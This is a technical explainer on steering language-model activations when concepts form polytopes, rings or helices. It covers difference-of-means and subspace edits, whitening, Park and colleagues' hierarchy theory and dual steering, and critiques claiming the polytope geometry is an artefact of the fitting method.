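# Steering language models when concepts are polytopes or curved manifolds

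## Activations, steering vectors and the shapes that concepts take

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing the numbers it computes as it runs, leaving its trained weights alone. The usual edit adds the same vector to those numbers on every run. This takes little computation, but it assumes that a concept such as sentiment, or the sex of the person under discussion, corresponds to a straight direction, so that moving further along it yields more of the concept. Researchers have since found concepts with other shapes. Kinds of animal lie at the corners of a solid figure, the days of the week lie around a ring, and whole numbers wind along a helix. For these concepts, one fixed vector may not be the right edit, and it is not obvious what should replace it.

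### From text to token probabilities

A transformer, the standard kind of language model today, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector of thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a model often used in these experiments. Each layer mixes in information from earlier positions in the text, does further computation, and adds its result to the vector it received. The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. An activation is the state of the residual stream at one layer and one token position, a point h in a space of d dimensions. For example, the activation at the word "Monday" after layer 2 is one point, and the activation at the full stop of the same sentence after layer 28 is another.

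At the top, the model converts the activation at the last position (after a standard rescaling) into a probability for every possible next token. Each token y in the vocabulary has a vector of its own, the unembedding vector u_y, and the dot product h·u_y is that token's score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

P(y | h) = exp(h·u_y) / Σ exp(h·u_y′), with the sum running over all tokens y′.

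Dividing one token's probability by another's cancels the sum, and taking the log gives log[P(y)/P(y′)] = h·(u_y − u_y′). Adding αv to h therefore shifts the log odds by αv·(u_y − u_y′), whatever h was. If v·(u_queen − u_king) equals 1, adding 2v multiplies the odds of "queen" over "king" by e², about 7.4, in every context. A straight direction therefore has a fixed effect at this last step, but an edit at layer 2 has no such guarantee because thirty layers of non-linear computation follow it.

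### Two ways to edit an activation

The first operation is addition, which *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) calls the classical recipe:

h′ = h + αv.

Here v is the steering vector and α is its strength. The vector usually comes from a subtraction, a practice that *Steering by Influence* (2026) traces to Subramani and colleagues in 2022 and Turner and colleagues in 2023, who used the difference between contrasting prompts. The prompts in a single pair also differ in incidental ways, such as wording, length and topic, and averaging over many prompts cancels much of this. The centroid of a concept's value is the average activation over all prompts that share that value. A difference of means is one centroid minus another, v = c_t − c_s, where s is the starting value and t is the target.

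For example, *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) puts each of the seven days into 20 sentence templates such as "On Monday, she missed her train." Averaging each day's activations over the templates gives seven centroids, and c_Friday − c_Monday is the vector from the Monday centroid to the Friday centroid.

The other operation is subspace replacement. It takes k perpendicular unit directions, the columns of a matrix Q, removes whatever the activation holds along them, and writes in a chosen value z:

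h′ = h − QQᵀh + Qz.

The value z may come from a centroid, from the activation on another prompt, or from a formula. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, distributed alignment search, in which a learned rotation defines the subspace and the value comes from a second prompt. If the subspace is the whole space, the edit replaces the entire activation. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) uses this as its basic intervention.

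Addition and replacement differ in how much they keep of what is specific to a prompt. The activation on a Monday prompt can be written as c_Monday + e, where e is its difference from the average for Monday prompts. Adding c_Friday − c_Monday gives c_Friday + e, which keeps all of e. Replacement erases the part of e inside the subspace and keeps the rest, which is a reason to prefer addition when the erased part matters. But the vector c_Friday − c_Monday is only meant for prompts that start at Monday. Adding it to a Wednesday prompt gives c_Wednesday + c_Friday − c_Monday + e, which may not be near any day, whereas replacement puts Friday's value in the subspace whatever the starting day.

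### The linear representation hypothesis

Steering with a fixed vector is based on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models encode concepts as directions in activation space, so that adding a direction adds the concept. The hypothesis grew out of a regularity that Mikolov and colleagues reported in word vectors in 2013. They found that "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", so one vector changes the sex in both pairs. Lee and colleagues credit Elhage and colleagues (2022) with popularising the modern claim, and count 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

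*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) separates three meanings of "linear representation". On the subspace reading, the differences between all matched pairs, such as king and queen or man and woman, are parallel. On the measurement reading, a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, can predict the concept's value. On the intervention reading, the one that matters for steering, adding a suitable vector changes that concept and no other. In the softmax formula, a male-to-female vector v needs v·(u_queen − u_king) > 0 and v·(u_roi − u_king) = 0, where "roi" is French for "king", so that the sex changes and the language stays English. The paper proves that a suitable inner product unifies the three readings. An inner product is a rule for measuring lengths and angles, and under this one, concepts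 that can vary freely of each other are at right angles.

That proof covers only the last layer. Lee and colleagues point out that experiments tend to find linear steering most effective in the middle layers, which the theorems don't cover, and that this mismatch remains unexplained. They also distinguish a strong hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, but the weak version is nearly impossible to refute because any concept that fails the test can be treated as an exception. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) similarly concludes that the hypothesis is "not one hypothesis but a family".

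Lee and colleagues argue that every claim of linearity should specify the model, layer, concept and dataset it applies to, and the findings they collect support this. GloVe, an early set of word vectors, solved 75% of analogies on the usual tests but fewer than 30% on a larger benchmark. Merullo and colleagues (2025) found linear structure for relations whose members often occur together in training text, such as country and capital, but not for rarer pairings such as company and chief executive. For steering, this means that linearity should be checked for each concept.

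Even straight concepts pose a further difficulty. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that a space of d dimensions holds at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If a model has more independent concepts than dimensions, some of their directions must overlap, and pushing along one also changes others. An edit can then only come close to leaving everything else alone.

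### Simplex, circle and helix

Some concepts have values with no order, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, where none is more or less of another. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, represent each value as a point and the concept as the convex hull of those points, which is the set of all their weighted averages. The convex hull of finitely many points is a polytope. If its k corners span k − 1 dimensions, the polytope is a simplex, which is a segment for two corners, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for the four kinds of animal. A two-valued concept is the smallest case, a segment with one direction along it. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) reports the same shapes for languages, with three languages at the corners of a triangle and four at those of a tetrahedron.

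Days of the week have an order, and the order closes on itself. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found them in calendar order around a circle inside GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. In the ideal case the centroid of day j is

c_j = μ + r[cos(2πj/7) a + sin(2πj/7) b],

where μ is the centre, r the radius, and a and b are perpendicular unit vectors. The angle is the intrinsic coordinate, the position measured along the shape itself. Real rings are somewhat irregular: Gupta and colleagues measured between 44 and 60 degrees from one day to the next, where a regular heptagon has 51. A heptagon is a polytope too, but no simplex, since seven corners in general position would need six dimensions and these seven lie close to a plane.

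The third shape is a helix, which combines a circle with a line. Lee and colleagues list numbers in two-digit addition as an example of a spiral representation, which Kantamneni and Tegmark reported in 2025 for GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B. A helix of period T puts the integer n at (r cos(2πn/T), r sin(2πn/T), bn) along three perpendicular directions. The first two coordinates trace a circle, and the angle around it gives the remainder of n after division by T. The third coordinate is the height, which is proportional to n. With a period of 10, the numbers 13 and 23 have the same angle but different heights.

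Whether shapes like these are "non-linear" depends on the meaning of the word. The weekday ring lies in a flat plane, and a linear map can recover the cosine and sine of the angle from the activation. Engels and colleagues therefore count the ring as linear in the sense that it lies in a low-dimensional flat subspace, and as non-linear only in the sense that this subspace has more than one dimension. A better candidate for a truly non-linear representation is the concentric, onion-like coding of token position that Csordás and colleagues (2024) found in the GRU, an older type of network.

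No single direction can capture the ring of days, even though the ring lies in a plane. If the days form a regular heptagon, projecting it onto the line through its centre and Monday puts Tuesday and Sunday at the same point. A fixed vector v can't represent "a day later" either, because adding it seven times would have to lead from Monday back to Monday, so 7v = 0 and v must be zero.

Counting dimensions doesn't show whether a feature is truly multidimensional, because several one-dimensional features together also fill several dimensions. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature irreducible when no rotation and shift of the axes splits it into parts that vary independently, or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude split into independent parts. Dog breeds at the corners of a simplex split into parts that never occur together, because a dog has one breed at a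 time. An ideal ring of weekdays splits in neither way, because the cosine of the angle determines the sine up to its sign, and the days use both coordinates together. By this definition, a simplex splits into separate features, one per corner, while an edit on a ring has to change two coordinates together.

A shape in a plot does not prove that the model computes with it. Lee and colleagues distinguish whether a model forms a representation, which a probe can detect, from whether later layers use it, which only an intervention can establish. Engels and colleagues intervened on the weekday and month circles and found that they help determine the model's answers.

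### What the edit has to achieve

Once the shape of a concept is known, the problem is to find an edit that changes one value of the concept into another and leaves everything else alone. For a two-valued concept, Park and colleagues (2024) required that adding the vector raise the probability of the concept without changing the probability of any other concept that can vary independently of it. This requirement is too weak for a concept with seven values, such as the days of the week, because an edit that moves Monday towards Friday must also stop at Friday. Success can then mean at least three things, and an edit may achieve one without the others.

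One requirement is that the edit reach its target. Difference of means meets this easily because a straight line joins any two points. Adding the vector c_Friday − c_Monday moves the average Monday activation exactly to the Friday centroid, whether the days lie on a ring, on a line or at the corners of a simplex. A high success rate between two fixed endpoints is therefore weak evidence about the shape of the concept.

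Another requirement is that a gradual edit pass sensibly through intermediate values. Wurgaft and colleagues moved activations in small steps from one day's centroid to another's. Along a straight path, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, while along a fitted curve it moved through the days in order. The requirement doesn't apply to mammal and bird, because nothing lies between them. For weekdays, it could mean only that an edit from Monday to Thursday passes through Tuesday and Wednesday, or also that a point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday means something.

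Gupta and colleagues give reason to doubt the stronger expectation. When they moved the activation up to halfway along the ring towards a neighbouring day, the model's predicted hour for an event changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push in an off-ring direction, derived from the difference between "late" and "early" prompts, changed it by one to two hours. They interpret the ring as seven discrete states. They add that weekdays are already a discrete concept, and they have not tested continuous ones such as colour. Whether halfway points should mean anything depends on the concept and can't be determined by fitting a smooth curve through seven centroids.

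The last demand is that the edit work from any starting value. On the simplex, bird minus mammal and bird minus reptile are different vectors with the same destination. On a curve even the same step changes direction as it goes round: Monday to Tuesday and Thursday to Friday point about 154 degrees apart on a regular heptagon, which is nearly opposite. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of text-to-image models, gives the general form. Let γ(z) be the point at position z on a curve. An edit that advances the position by α adds

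γ(z + α) − γ(z).

If the curve is a straight line, γ(z) = c + zw, the difference is αw regardless of z, so this is ordinary steering with a fixed vector. On any other curve, the vector to add generally depends on where the activation starts. Even prompts that share a starting value can respond differently to steering. Gao and colleagues tested 100 concepts and found that outcomes vary between inputs even when the steering vectors are well aligned with the target, which they attributed to overlap among concepts. An average success rate over many prompts can hide the starting points from which an edit fails.

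## Moving between the corners of a categorical concept

The obvious way to turn mammal into bird is to add the bird corner minus the mammal corner. This vertex-difference vector is well defined only if each corner is a definite point, but the linear representation hypothesis gives each corner only a direction, not a length. Doubling the mammal vector keeps its direction the same but changes the direction of the difference. Park and colleagues (2024) gave the corners definite positions and derived what follows for the vectors between them. They work in the output space, where the final activation is multiplied by the unembedding vectors, and they first decide how to measure angles there.

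### Whitening the output space

The model's output probabilities don't determine which vectors are perpendicular. Suppose we replace every unembedding vector u_y with A(u_y − u₀) and every activation h with (Aᵀ)⁻¹h, where A is any invertible matrix and u₀ is any fixed vector. The new dot product is h·u_y − h·u₀. The second term is the same for every token, so the softmax cancels it and every probability stays the same. But two vectors that are perpendicular in the old coordinates may be far from perpendicular in the new ones.

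Park and colleagues (2023) therefore let meaning decide, by using the inner product that puts concepts which can vary freely of each other at right angles. They call such concepts causally separable and the rule a causal inner product. To estimate it, Park and colleagues whiten the unembedding vectors:

g(y) = Σ^(−1/2)(u_y − ū),

where ū is the mean of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary and Σ is their covariance matrix. After whitening, the cloud of tokens has the same spread in every direction, and the ordinary dot product serves as the causal inner product. *When Language Representations Interact* gives the equivalent recipe of leaving the vectors as they are and measuring with xᵀΣ⁻¹y.

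Suppose the vocabulary has a variance of 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and two concepts have the vectors (2, 1) and (2, −1). The angle between them is about 53 degrees. Whitening halves the first coordinate, giving (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. The two concepts seemed to overlap only because the vocabulary varies more along the first axis than the second.

An edit v computed in whitened coordinates must be converted to Σ^(−1/2)v before it is added to the model's activation, because activations transform in the opposite way to unembeddings.

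### Why "is an animal" has a length

Word pairs such as "king" and "queen" define a direction for sex, but "is an animal" has no such pairs, because no word means the same as "dog" except for not being an animal. Park and colleagues (2024) instead define the vector by the effects that adding it must have. As in the 2023 definition, it must raise the concept's probability and leave causally separable concepts unchanged. The new definition also requires it to leave the relative odds of different kinds of animal unchanged. If adding the "animal" vector also favoured mammals over birds, the vector would mix the concept of an animal with the distinction between mammals and birds.

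The extra condition is what gives the vector a length. Apply it to the words "dog" and "cat". Adding αv changes their log odds by αv·(g(dog) − g(cat)), so this dot product must be zero, and "cat" must lie exactly as far along the animal direction as "dog". The same holds for two words that are not animals, such as "flower" and "car". The direction therefore divides the vocabulary into two groups, with a single position for each. A suitable choice of origin puts the non-animals at 0 and the animals at some positive number b, and Park and colleagues take b as the length of the animal vector. It follows that

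v_animal · g(y) = b² if y is an animal, and 0 otherwise.

No trained model will satisfy this exactly. Park and colleagues expect the words to scatter around the two values, with a spread that is small compared with the gap between them.

The estimate uses only the unembedding matrix and a list of words, with no prompts. For "is an animal", Park and colleagues take the whitened vectors of all animal words and compute their mean m and covariance C. The direction is C⁻¹m, scaled to length 1, and the length of the final vector is the average projection of the animal words onto that direction. Because there are fewer words than dimensions, they use a regularised estimate of C and a pseudo-inverse. This is a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for separating classes. Multiplying by C⁻¹ gives less weight to the directions in which animals differ from each other, so "dog" and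 "cat" have nearly equal projections. Park and colleagues found that words scattered more widely when projected onto the plain mean m.

### Corners, differences and hierarchies

Once the vectors have lengths, mammal, bird, reptile and fish each have a definite point, and the polytope is the convex hull of the four. Any list of attributes has a polytope in this sense, even an unrelated set such as dog, sandwich and running. To show that a natural concept forms a simplex, Park and colleagues must also assume that the model can assign any probabilities to the concept's values. If three corners lay on one line, moving along it to raise the third value's probability would always change the odds between the first two. The assumption requires that the third can be raised without changing those odds, so the third corner must lie off the line, and the three form a triangle. Repeating the argument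 shows that k corners need k − 1 dimensions.

Given these dot products, adding the scaled vertex difference α(v_bird − v_mammal) raises the score of every bird word by αb²_bird and lowers the score of every mammal word by αb²_mammal. A word that is neither has a dot product of zero with both vectors, so its score doesn't change. Adding αv_bird alone would raise the bird words' scores and leave the mammal words' scores unchanged, so on a prompt that already favours mammals, the bird scores would have to rise enough to overtake them.

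Kinds of animal also belong to a hierarchy, and Park and colleagues prove that the hierarchy appears as right angles. Their basic result is that v_animal is perpendicular to v_mammal − v_animal. The dot product of v_mammal − v_animal with a word's vector has one value for all mammals, another for all other animals, and zero for everything that isn't an animal. The difference is therefore a steering vector for the choice between mammals and other animals. By definition, v_animal has no effect on choices among animals, so the two vectors are perpendicular under the causal inner product.

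By the same reasoning, v_animal is perpendicular to v_bird − v_mammal, and the plant-to-animal vector is perpendicular to the mammal-to-bird vector. Each level of the hierarchy has its own polytope in its own set of directions. The bird vector, for instance, is the sum of v_animal and the perpendicular part v_bird − v_animal. The first part raises all animal words equally, and the second cancels that rise for every animal that isn't a bird, so their sum raises only bird words. The shared v_animal cancels out of the difference v_bird − v_mammal.

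### The WordNet tests

Park and colleagues tested the theory with WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms into sets and arranges the sets in a hierarchy, so that "dog" falls under mammal and animal. They kept the 593 noun sets and 364 verb sets that had at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a Google model with 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions. For each set, they estimated a vector from 70% of the words and projected the remaining 30% onto it. Divided by the squared length of the vector, these projections should be 1 for words in the set and 0 for other words. The projections averaged close to 1 for held-out words and close to 0 for random words. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the projections for held-out words fell to about 0, so the result depends on what the words mean. Meta's LLaMA-3-8B gave largely the same results.

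To test for right angles, they measured the cosine between each child-minus-parent vector and the parent vector, and found values close to 0. This is not enough evidence by itself, since two random vectors in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. But when they used a randomly chosen set as the parent, the cosine was far from 0, because subtracting an unrelated vector leaves a large negative component along it. For example, if p and q are perpendicular vectors of equal length, the cosine between q − p and p is −0.71. A cosine near 0 therefore means that the child vector's component along the parent vector is almost equal to the parent vector itself.

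A second control, with shuffled unembeddings, was more troubling because the cosines were again close to 0 even though the shuffling had destroyed the meaning. The nested word lists are a likely cause. Every mammal word is also on the animal list, and Park and colleagues show that averages over nested lists are nearly perpendicular even for independent random vectors, once these are centred and whitened. When they broke the nesting by drawing 70% of the words separately for each set, the cosines stayed near 0 for the real unembeddings but moved away from 0 for the shuffled ones. The right angles also disappeared when they centred the vectors without whitening them. Researchers still dispute what the right angles reveal about the model. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that such polytopes and orthogonality occur "practically everywhere", and *Hierarchical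 Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) obtains near-orthogonality from word co-occurrence alone.

Park and colleagues also report what they call an intervention, in which they computed how much adding the vector for a contrast high in the hierarchy, such as plant to animal, changes the log odds between pairs of words. Adding this vector should have a large effect on the log odds between a plant word and an animal word, but should not change those between a mammal word and a reptile word.

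| Vector added | Change in log odds for that contrast | Contrast lower down | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The averages agree with the theory. A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds by about 170, while the changes lower down are close to zero. The standard deviations over word pairs fit the theory less well. A shift of 1.22 multiplies the odds by about 3.4, so the plant-to-animal vector changes the odds appreciably for many individual pairs of mammal and reptile words, and these changes cancel only in the average. The vectors in this test also came from the full word lists, with no words held out.

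The intervention also did not involve running the model on any text. At the last step, the change in log odds is v·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)) for any prompt, so Park and colleagues could compute it from the unembedding matrix alone. They tested the geometry that steering would rely on, but did not steer the model and examine the text it wrote or its full set of next-word probabilities.

Their construction also applies only to the output space. Whitening uses the unembedding vectors, which act only on the final activation, and Park and colleagues call the geometry of the internal layers an important open question. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence of hierarchy in the intermediate layers of four models, using a different linear method whose accuracy ranges from about 0.5 to 0.9 depending on the model and the subject area. But anyone who steers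 at a middle layer has to use the difference between two centroids, and no theorem guarantees that adding it won't affect the fish concept.

### Three corners in a plane

A small example shows how the possible edits behave. Let a, b and c be the vectors for mammal, bird and fish, after subtracting their average and scaling each to length 1. Subtracting the average doesn't change the odds among the three. If the vectors form an equilateral triangle, each has a dot product of 1 with itself and −1/2 with each of the others, and a + b + c = 0. Suppose that each value has a single token whose unembedding is that value's vector, and that an activation "at mammal" is a. The scores and probabilities are then as follows.

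| Start | Edit | Result | Scores (mammal, bird, fish) | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | none | a | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 69%, 15%, 15% |
| a | add b | a + b | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 45%, 45%, 10% |
| a | add b − a | b | −1/2, 1, −1/2 | 15%, 69%, 15% |
| c | add b − a | c + b − a | −2, 1, 1 | 2%, 49%, 49% |
| c | replace with b | b | −1/2, 1, −1/2 | 15%, 69%, 15% |

Adding b to a mammal prompt leaves mammal and bird tied because the mammal component is still there. Adding b − a removes that component and lands exactly on bird. Adding b − a to a fish prompt subtracts a mammal component that wasn't there and leaves the fish component in place, so bird and fish tie.

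The reason lies in one line of algebra. The edit changes the score of fish by

c·(b − a) = c·b − c·a = −1/2 − (−1/2) = 0.

This cancellation helps on a mammal prompt, because the edit changes mammal and bird but leaves fish unchanged. It causes the problem on a fish prompt, where the edit needs to lower fish. The cancellation requires c to have the same dot product with a as with b. This always holds in the theory of Park and colleagues, because a fish word has a dot product of zero with both the bird vector and the mammal vector before centring. It holds only roughly in a real model. If fish words lie somewhat nearer to birds than to mammals, the edit raises them too.

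Steering more strongly can break the tie. Adding 2(b − a) to c gives bird a score of 2.5 against 1 for fish, or odds of about 4.5 to 1 in favor of bird. But the strength that is right for mammal prompts is too weak for fish prompts.

One remedy is to choose the vector by the starting value, b − a for mammals and b − c for fish. This requires knowing where the prompt starts, which may be between corners. Subspace replacement doesn't require this. It splits the activation into h_in, which lies in the plane of the triangle, and h_out, which is perpendicular to it. Because a, b and c lie in the plane, h_out has a dot product of zero with each of them, so only h_in affects the odds among the three. The method then replaces h_in with b, so the result is b + h_out whether h_in was a, c or a mixture such as 0.6a + 0.4c. This preserves h_out's contribution to other choices, such as between "eagle"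 and "sparrow".

The price is that a prompt that leaned only slightly towards mammal, with h_in = 0.2a, receives a full-length b like any other.

### Halfway in logits is not halfway in probability

An edit that ends at a corner can still give poor results at intermediate strengths. These strengths matter even though no category lies between mammal and bird, because people can choose how strongly to apply a steering vector and often stop short of the full distance. At half strength, they might reasonably hope for a model that writes about mammals half the time and birds half the time, but a straight path doesn't produce that.

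Suppose the model's probabilities for mammal, bird and fish are (0.90, 0.01, 0.09) at one end of the path and (0.01, 0.90, 0.09) at the other. An equal mixture of these is (0.455, 0.455, 0.09). At the midpoint of the straight path between the two activations, each score, or logit, is the average of its values at the ends. Averaging logits means taking the geometric mean of the probabilities and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The geometric mean of 0.90 and 0.01 is about 0.095, far below their average of 0.455, while the geometric mean of 0.09 and 0.09 is still 0.09. Dividing the three means by their sum, 0.28, gives about (0.34, 0.34, 0.32). Fish has risen from 9% to 32%, although neither end of the path favours it and the vector doesn't change its logit.

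A constant score therefore doesn't mean a constant probability. Fish's score stays the same, but near the midpoint neither mammal nor bird scores highly, so fish takes a larger share of the probability. In general, if two values have probabilities p and q at one end and q and p at the other, and a third has probability r at both, then the third has probability r/(r + 2√(pq)) at the midpoint. The effect grows as each end favors one of the first two values more strongly over the other. If the probabilities of mammal, bird and fish are (0.900, 0.001, 0.099) at one end and (0.001, 0.900, 0.099) at the other, fish reaches 62% at the midpoint and becomes the most likely output. Whitening doesn't prevent this, because a linear change of coordinates keeps straight paths straight.

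Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, make the same criticism of the earlier papers. They point out that keeping particular logit differences constant does not keep probabilities constant, because the softmax also depends on every other logit. The right angles in the 2024 theory guarantee that an edit preserves the odds within certain pairs of words, but the total probability of each pair can still change.

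### Steering by moving the average unembedding

The method that Park and colleagues (2026) propose, dual steering, starts from a second way to describe an activation. Alongside h, they consider the average unembedding vector under the probabilities that h produces:

φ(h) = Σ P(y | h) u_y.

They call φ(h) the dual coordinate of h. In the three-corner example it is p_a a + p_b b + p_c c, a point inside the triangle whose position encodes the three probabilities. Moving from φ in the direction b − a by an amount t gives

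(p_a − t)a + (p_b + t)b + p_c c.

Probability moves from mammal to bird while fish stays at 9%. Mammal and bird are equally likely at t = 0.445, and by t = 0.89 their original probabilities have swapped. So the vertex-difference vector works when added to φ instead of h.

The corresponding path in activation space is curved. Relative to fish, the score of mammal starts at log(0.90/0.09) = 2.30 and that of bird at log(0.01/0.09) = −2.20. Halfway along the straight path, both scores are 0.05, about level with fish. In the equal mixture, both are 1.62, well above fish. So even when the concept is a polytope, an edit that keeps the other categories' probabilities fixed at every steering strength follows a curve.

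When there are more tokens than dimensions, no activation produces most mixtures exactly. Each point on a straight path in φ then gives the distribution closest to the mixture among those the model can produce, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Park and colleagues compare the paths to logical operators. A straight path in h behaves like AND, because it favours outputs that are plausible at both ends, and a straight path in φ behaves like OR. They demonstrate this with MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions to images. Halfway in h between the captions "a black dog" and "a white dog", the probability of a picture of a black-and-white dog is much higher than at either end.

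For steering, they begin with a linear probe β, a vector for which β·h predicts whether a two-valued concept is present. The usual practice adds β to h. Park and colleagues regard this as a mismatch of types: β is something that measures activations, and it belongs in the space of φ. Dual steering accordingly looks for the activation h_t that satisfies

φ(h_t) = φ(h₀) + tβ.

They prove that this is the least disruptive way to reach a given probe reading. Among all activations with β·h = c, it reaches the one that minimizes the KL divergence from the original output distribution to the new one. Along the flat surface β·h = c, that divergence stops changing only where φ(h) − φ(h₀) is perpendicular to the surface, and therefore parallel to β, which is the condition in the dual steering equation.

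Under stronger assumptions, minimising the divergence for a fixed c also minimises side effects on everything other than the concept. The vocabulary must consist of pairs that differ only in the concept, such as "father" and "mother", and neutral words such as "friend". The concept must have the same odds in every pair, and the probe reading alone must determine those odds. The divergence then splits into a part for the concept, which is fixed once c is fixed, and a part for everything else, so only the second part is left to minimise. With the KL divergence taken in the opposite direction, which corresponds to straight paths in h, the concept's part also depends on how much probability the pairs hold after the edit. Moving probability from the pairs to neutral words then reduces the total, which is how Park and colleagues explain the leakage seen with ordinary steering.

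In practice there is no formula that turns φ back into h, so they take many small steps. The rate at which φ changes with h is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors under the model's current probabilities. Each step solves

(Cov[u | h] + αI) v = β

for v and moves h a short way along it. The term αI, with α = 0.005, is there because a confident model breaks the unregularised equation. If all the probability is on "father" and "uncle", the covariance contains no variation from male to female words, and no small step in h can produce the required change in φ. Along such directions the regularised step is close to ordinary addition of β, which spreads the probability over more words until the covariance does contain the concept. All this costs far more than adding one vector. To keep it manageable for a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, Park and colleagues compute the covariance over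 the 20,000 likeliest tokens and solve each system approximately.

They tested the method on Gemma-3-4B, using prompts from a large collection of web text and more than 300 word pairs. The concepts included changing verbs to the third person, the past tense or the "-ing" form, and translating English words into French. Both dual and ordinary steering brought the probability of the target concept close to 1, but they affected other words differently along the way. For the prompt ending "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", likely next words included "maintain" and "operate". Ordinary steering towards the third person gave the word "to" considerable probability at intermediate strengths, while dual steering moved probability directly from "maintain" to "maintains" and from "operate" to "operates". In MetaCLIP-2, ordinary steering from cat to dog made a picture containing both animals the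 top result partway along, much as fish rises in the three-corner example. In experiments with weekdays, unrelated tokens also gained probability midway.

As the target concept grew more probable, Park and colleagues tracked the total probability of the word pairs, the KL divergence between the old and new distributions over everything except the concept, and changes in the ranking of the most likely words. Dual steering did better on all three, but its advantage depends on the vector. When they used a difference of means (the difference between average activations), plain addition often kept the total probability of the pairs steady and so kept the KL divergence low, though the rankings could still shift considerably. Someone who already steers with a difference of means at the last layer may therefore gain less from dual steering than someone who steers with another kind of probe.

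The theorem's assumption about the probe also failed in their experiments. At the same probe reading, activations produced by dual steering usually gave the target concept a lower probability than natural activations did, so the reading does not determine the odds. Dual steering still kept its advantage. The experiments cover only two-valued concepts, although the calculation with mammal, bird and fish suggests that the method should carry over to concepts with three or more corners. Park and colleagues also tested only the representations that feed directly into the softmax, and they leave the intermediate layers, where steering more often takes place, to future work.

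## Whether the simplices are real and whether the model uses them

Vertex differences and dual steering both assume that the corners are real. But a method that fits a vector to a list of words will return a corner for any list, and four corners will form a tetrahedron even if the lists are arbitrary. The shape may therefore come from the fitting procedure rather than the concept. Even if it comes from the concept, the model may not use it.

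### Nonsense categories

Satvik Golechha, Lucius Bushnaq, Euan Ong, Neeraj Kayal and Nandi Schoots attribute the orthogonality and polytope results of Park and colleagues to the procedure. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a blog post for ICLR 2025, they call these results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". An earlier, shorter post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, presented the first experiments. Both posts apply the original method to cases that should not have this geometry.

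In one experiment, ChatGPT supplied five categories of about 100 unrelated words each. The first began with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus". In the plots, these nonsense categories formed a simplex, as the kinds of animal do, and showed the right angles that Park and colleagues had found for hierarchies. A reader of the shorter post suspected that ChatGPT's choices were not random enough and drew tokens from Gemma's vocabulary instead. The simplices appeared again, but they were smaller than the animal simplex and the right angles looked less clean.

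Another experiment used words for joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. Because joy and sadness are opposites, Golechha and colleagues expected joy words to have negative projections onto the sadness vector, but the projections were close to zero. The researchers also replaced Gemma's trained unembedding matrix with a random one, as in a model before training. The animal lists still formed polytopes, and the right angles remained.

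### How the fit produces the shape

Suppose a model has at least as many dimensions as tokens. With a suitable choice of origin, whitening then puts all the token vectors at right angles to each other. Take six tokens with perpendicular unit vectors a to f, and invent a category that contains the first three. Under the length rule of Park and colleagues, its vector is the average m = (a + b + c)/3, which has a dot product of 1/3 with each member, equal to its own squared length, and 0 with every other token. Now let the first token form a subcategory by itself, with vector a. The test for a right angle between parent and child-minus-parent gives

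m·(a − m) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0.

The made-up hierarchy gives an exact right angle. Any other grouping of the six tokens would also pass, for any unembedding matrix with linearly independent rows.

Gemma-2B has far more tokens than its 2,048 dimensions, so the token vectors can't all be perpendicular. Golechha and colleagues argue that most will still be nearly perpendicular, as random vectors are in so many dimensions. Whitening has a similar effect on the model's actual token vectors. If they are about equally long afterwards, the squared cosine averaged over all pairs must be about 1/2,048, whatever the tokens mean. But this is only an average, so "dog" and "cat" can still have a large cosine if most other pairs have small ones. Whitening alone therefore doesn't explain why a particular pair of concepts is perpendicular.

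The simplices need even less explanation, because five random vectors in 2,048 dimensions practically always form one. They fail to only if they fit into three dimensions. It is also easy to make words gather at the corners. A vector whose dot product is 1 with each of the 100 words in one list and 0 with each of the 400 words in the other four has to satisfy 500 equations in 2,048 unknowns, and such a vector exists for almost any five lists. Park and colleagues plotted the animal polytope with the same words they had used to fit its corners, so the plot would probably have looked much the same for lists of unrelated words.

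### Park's reply

In the comments on the shorter post, Kiho Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and pointed to new ones in a revised version of the paper. Park also objected that the emotion plot never used a vector for joy. With a joy vector estimated from the critics' lists, the cosine between joy and sadness was 0.22, so the two vectors are not perpendicular. The theory predicts a positive cosine for two kinds of emotion because both vectors contain the emotion vector.

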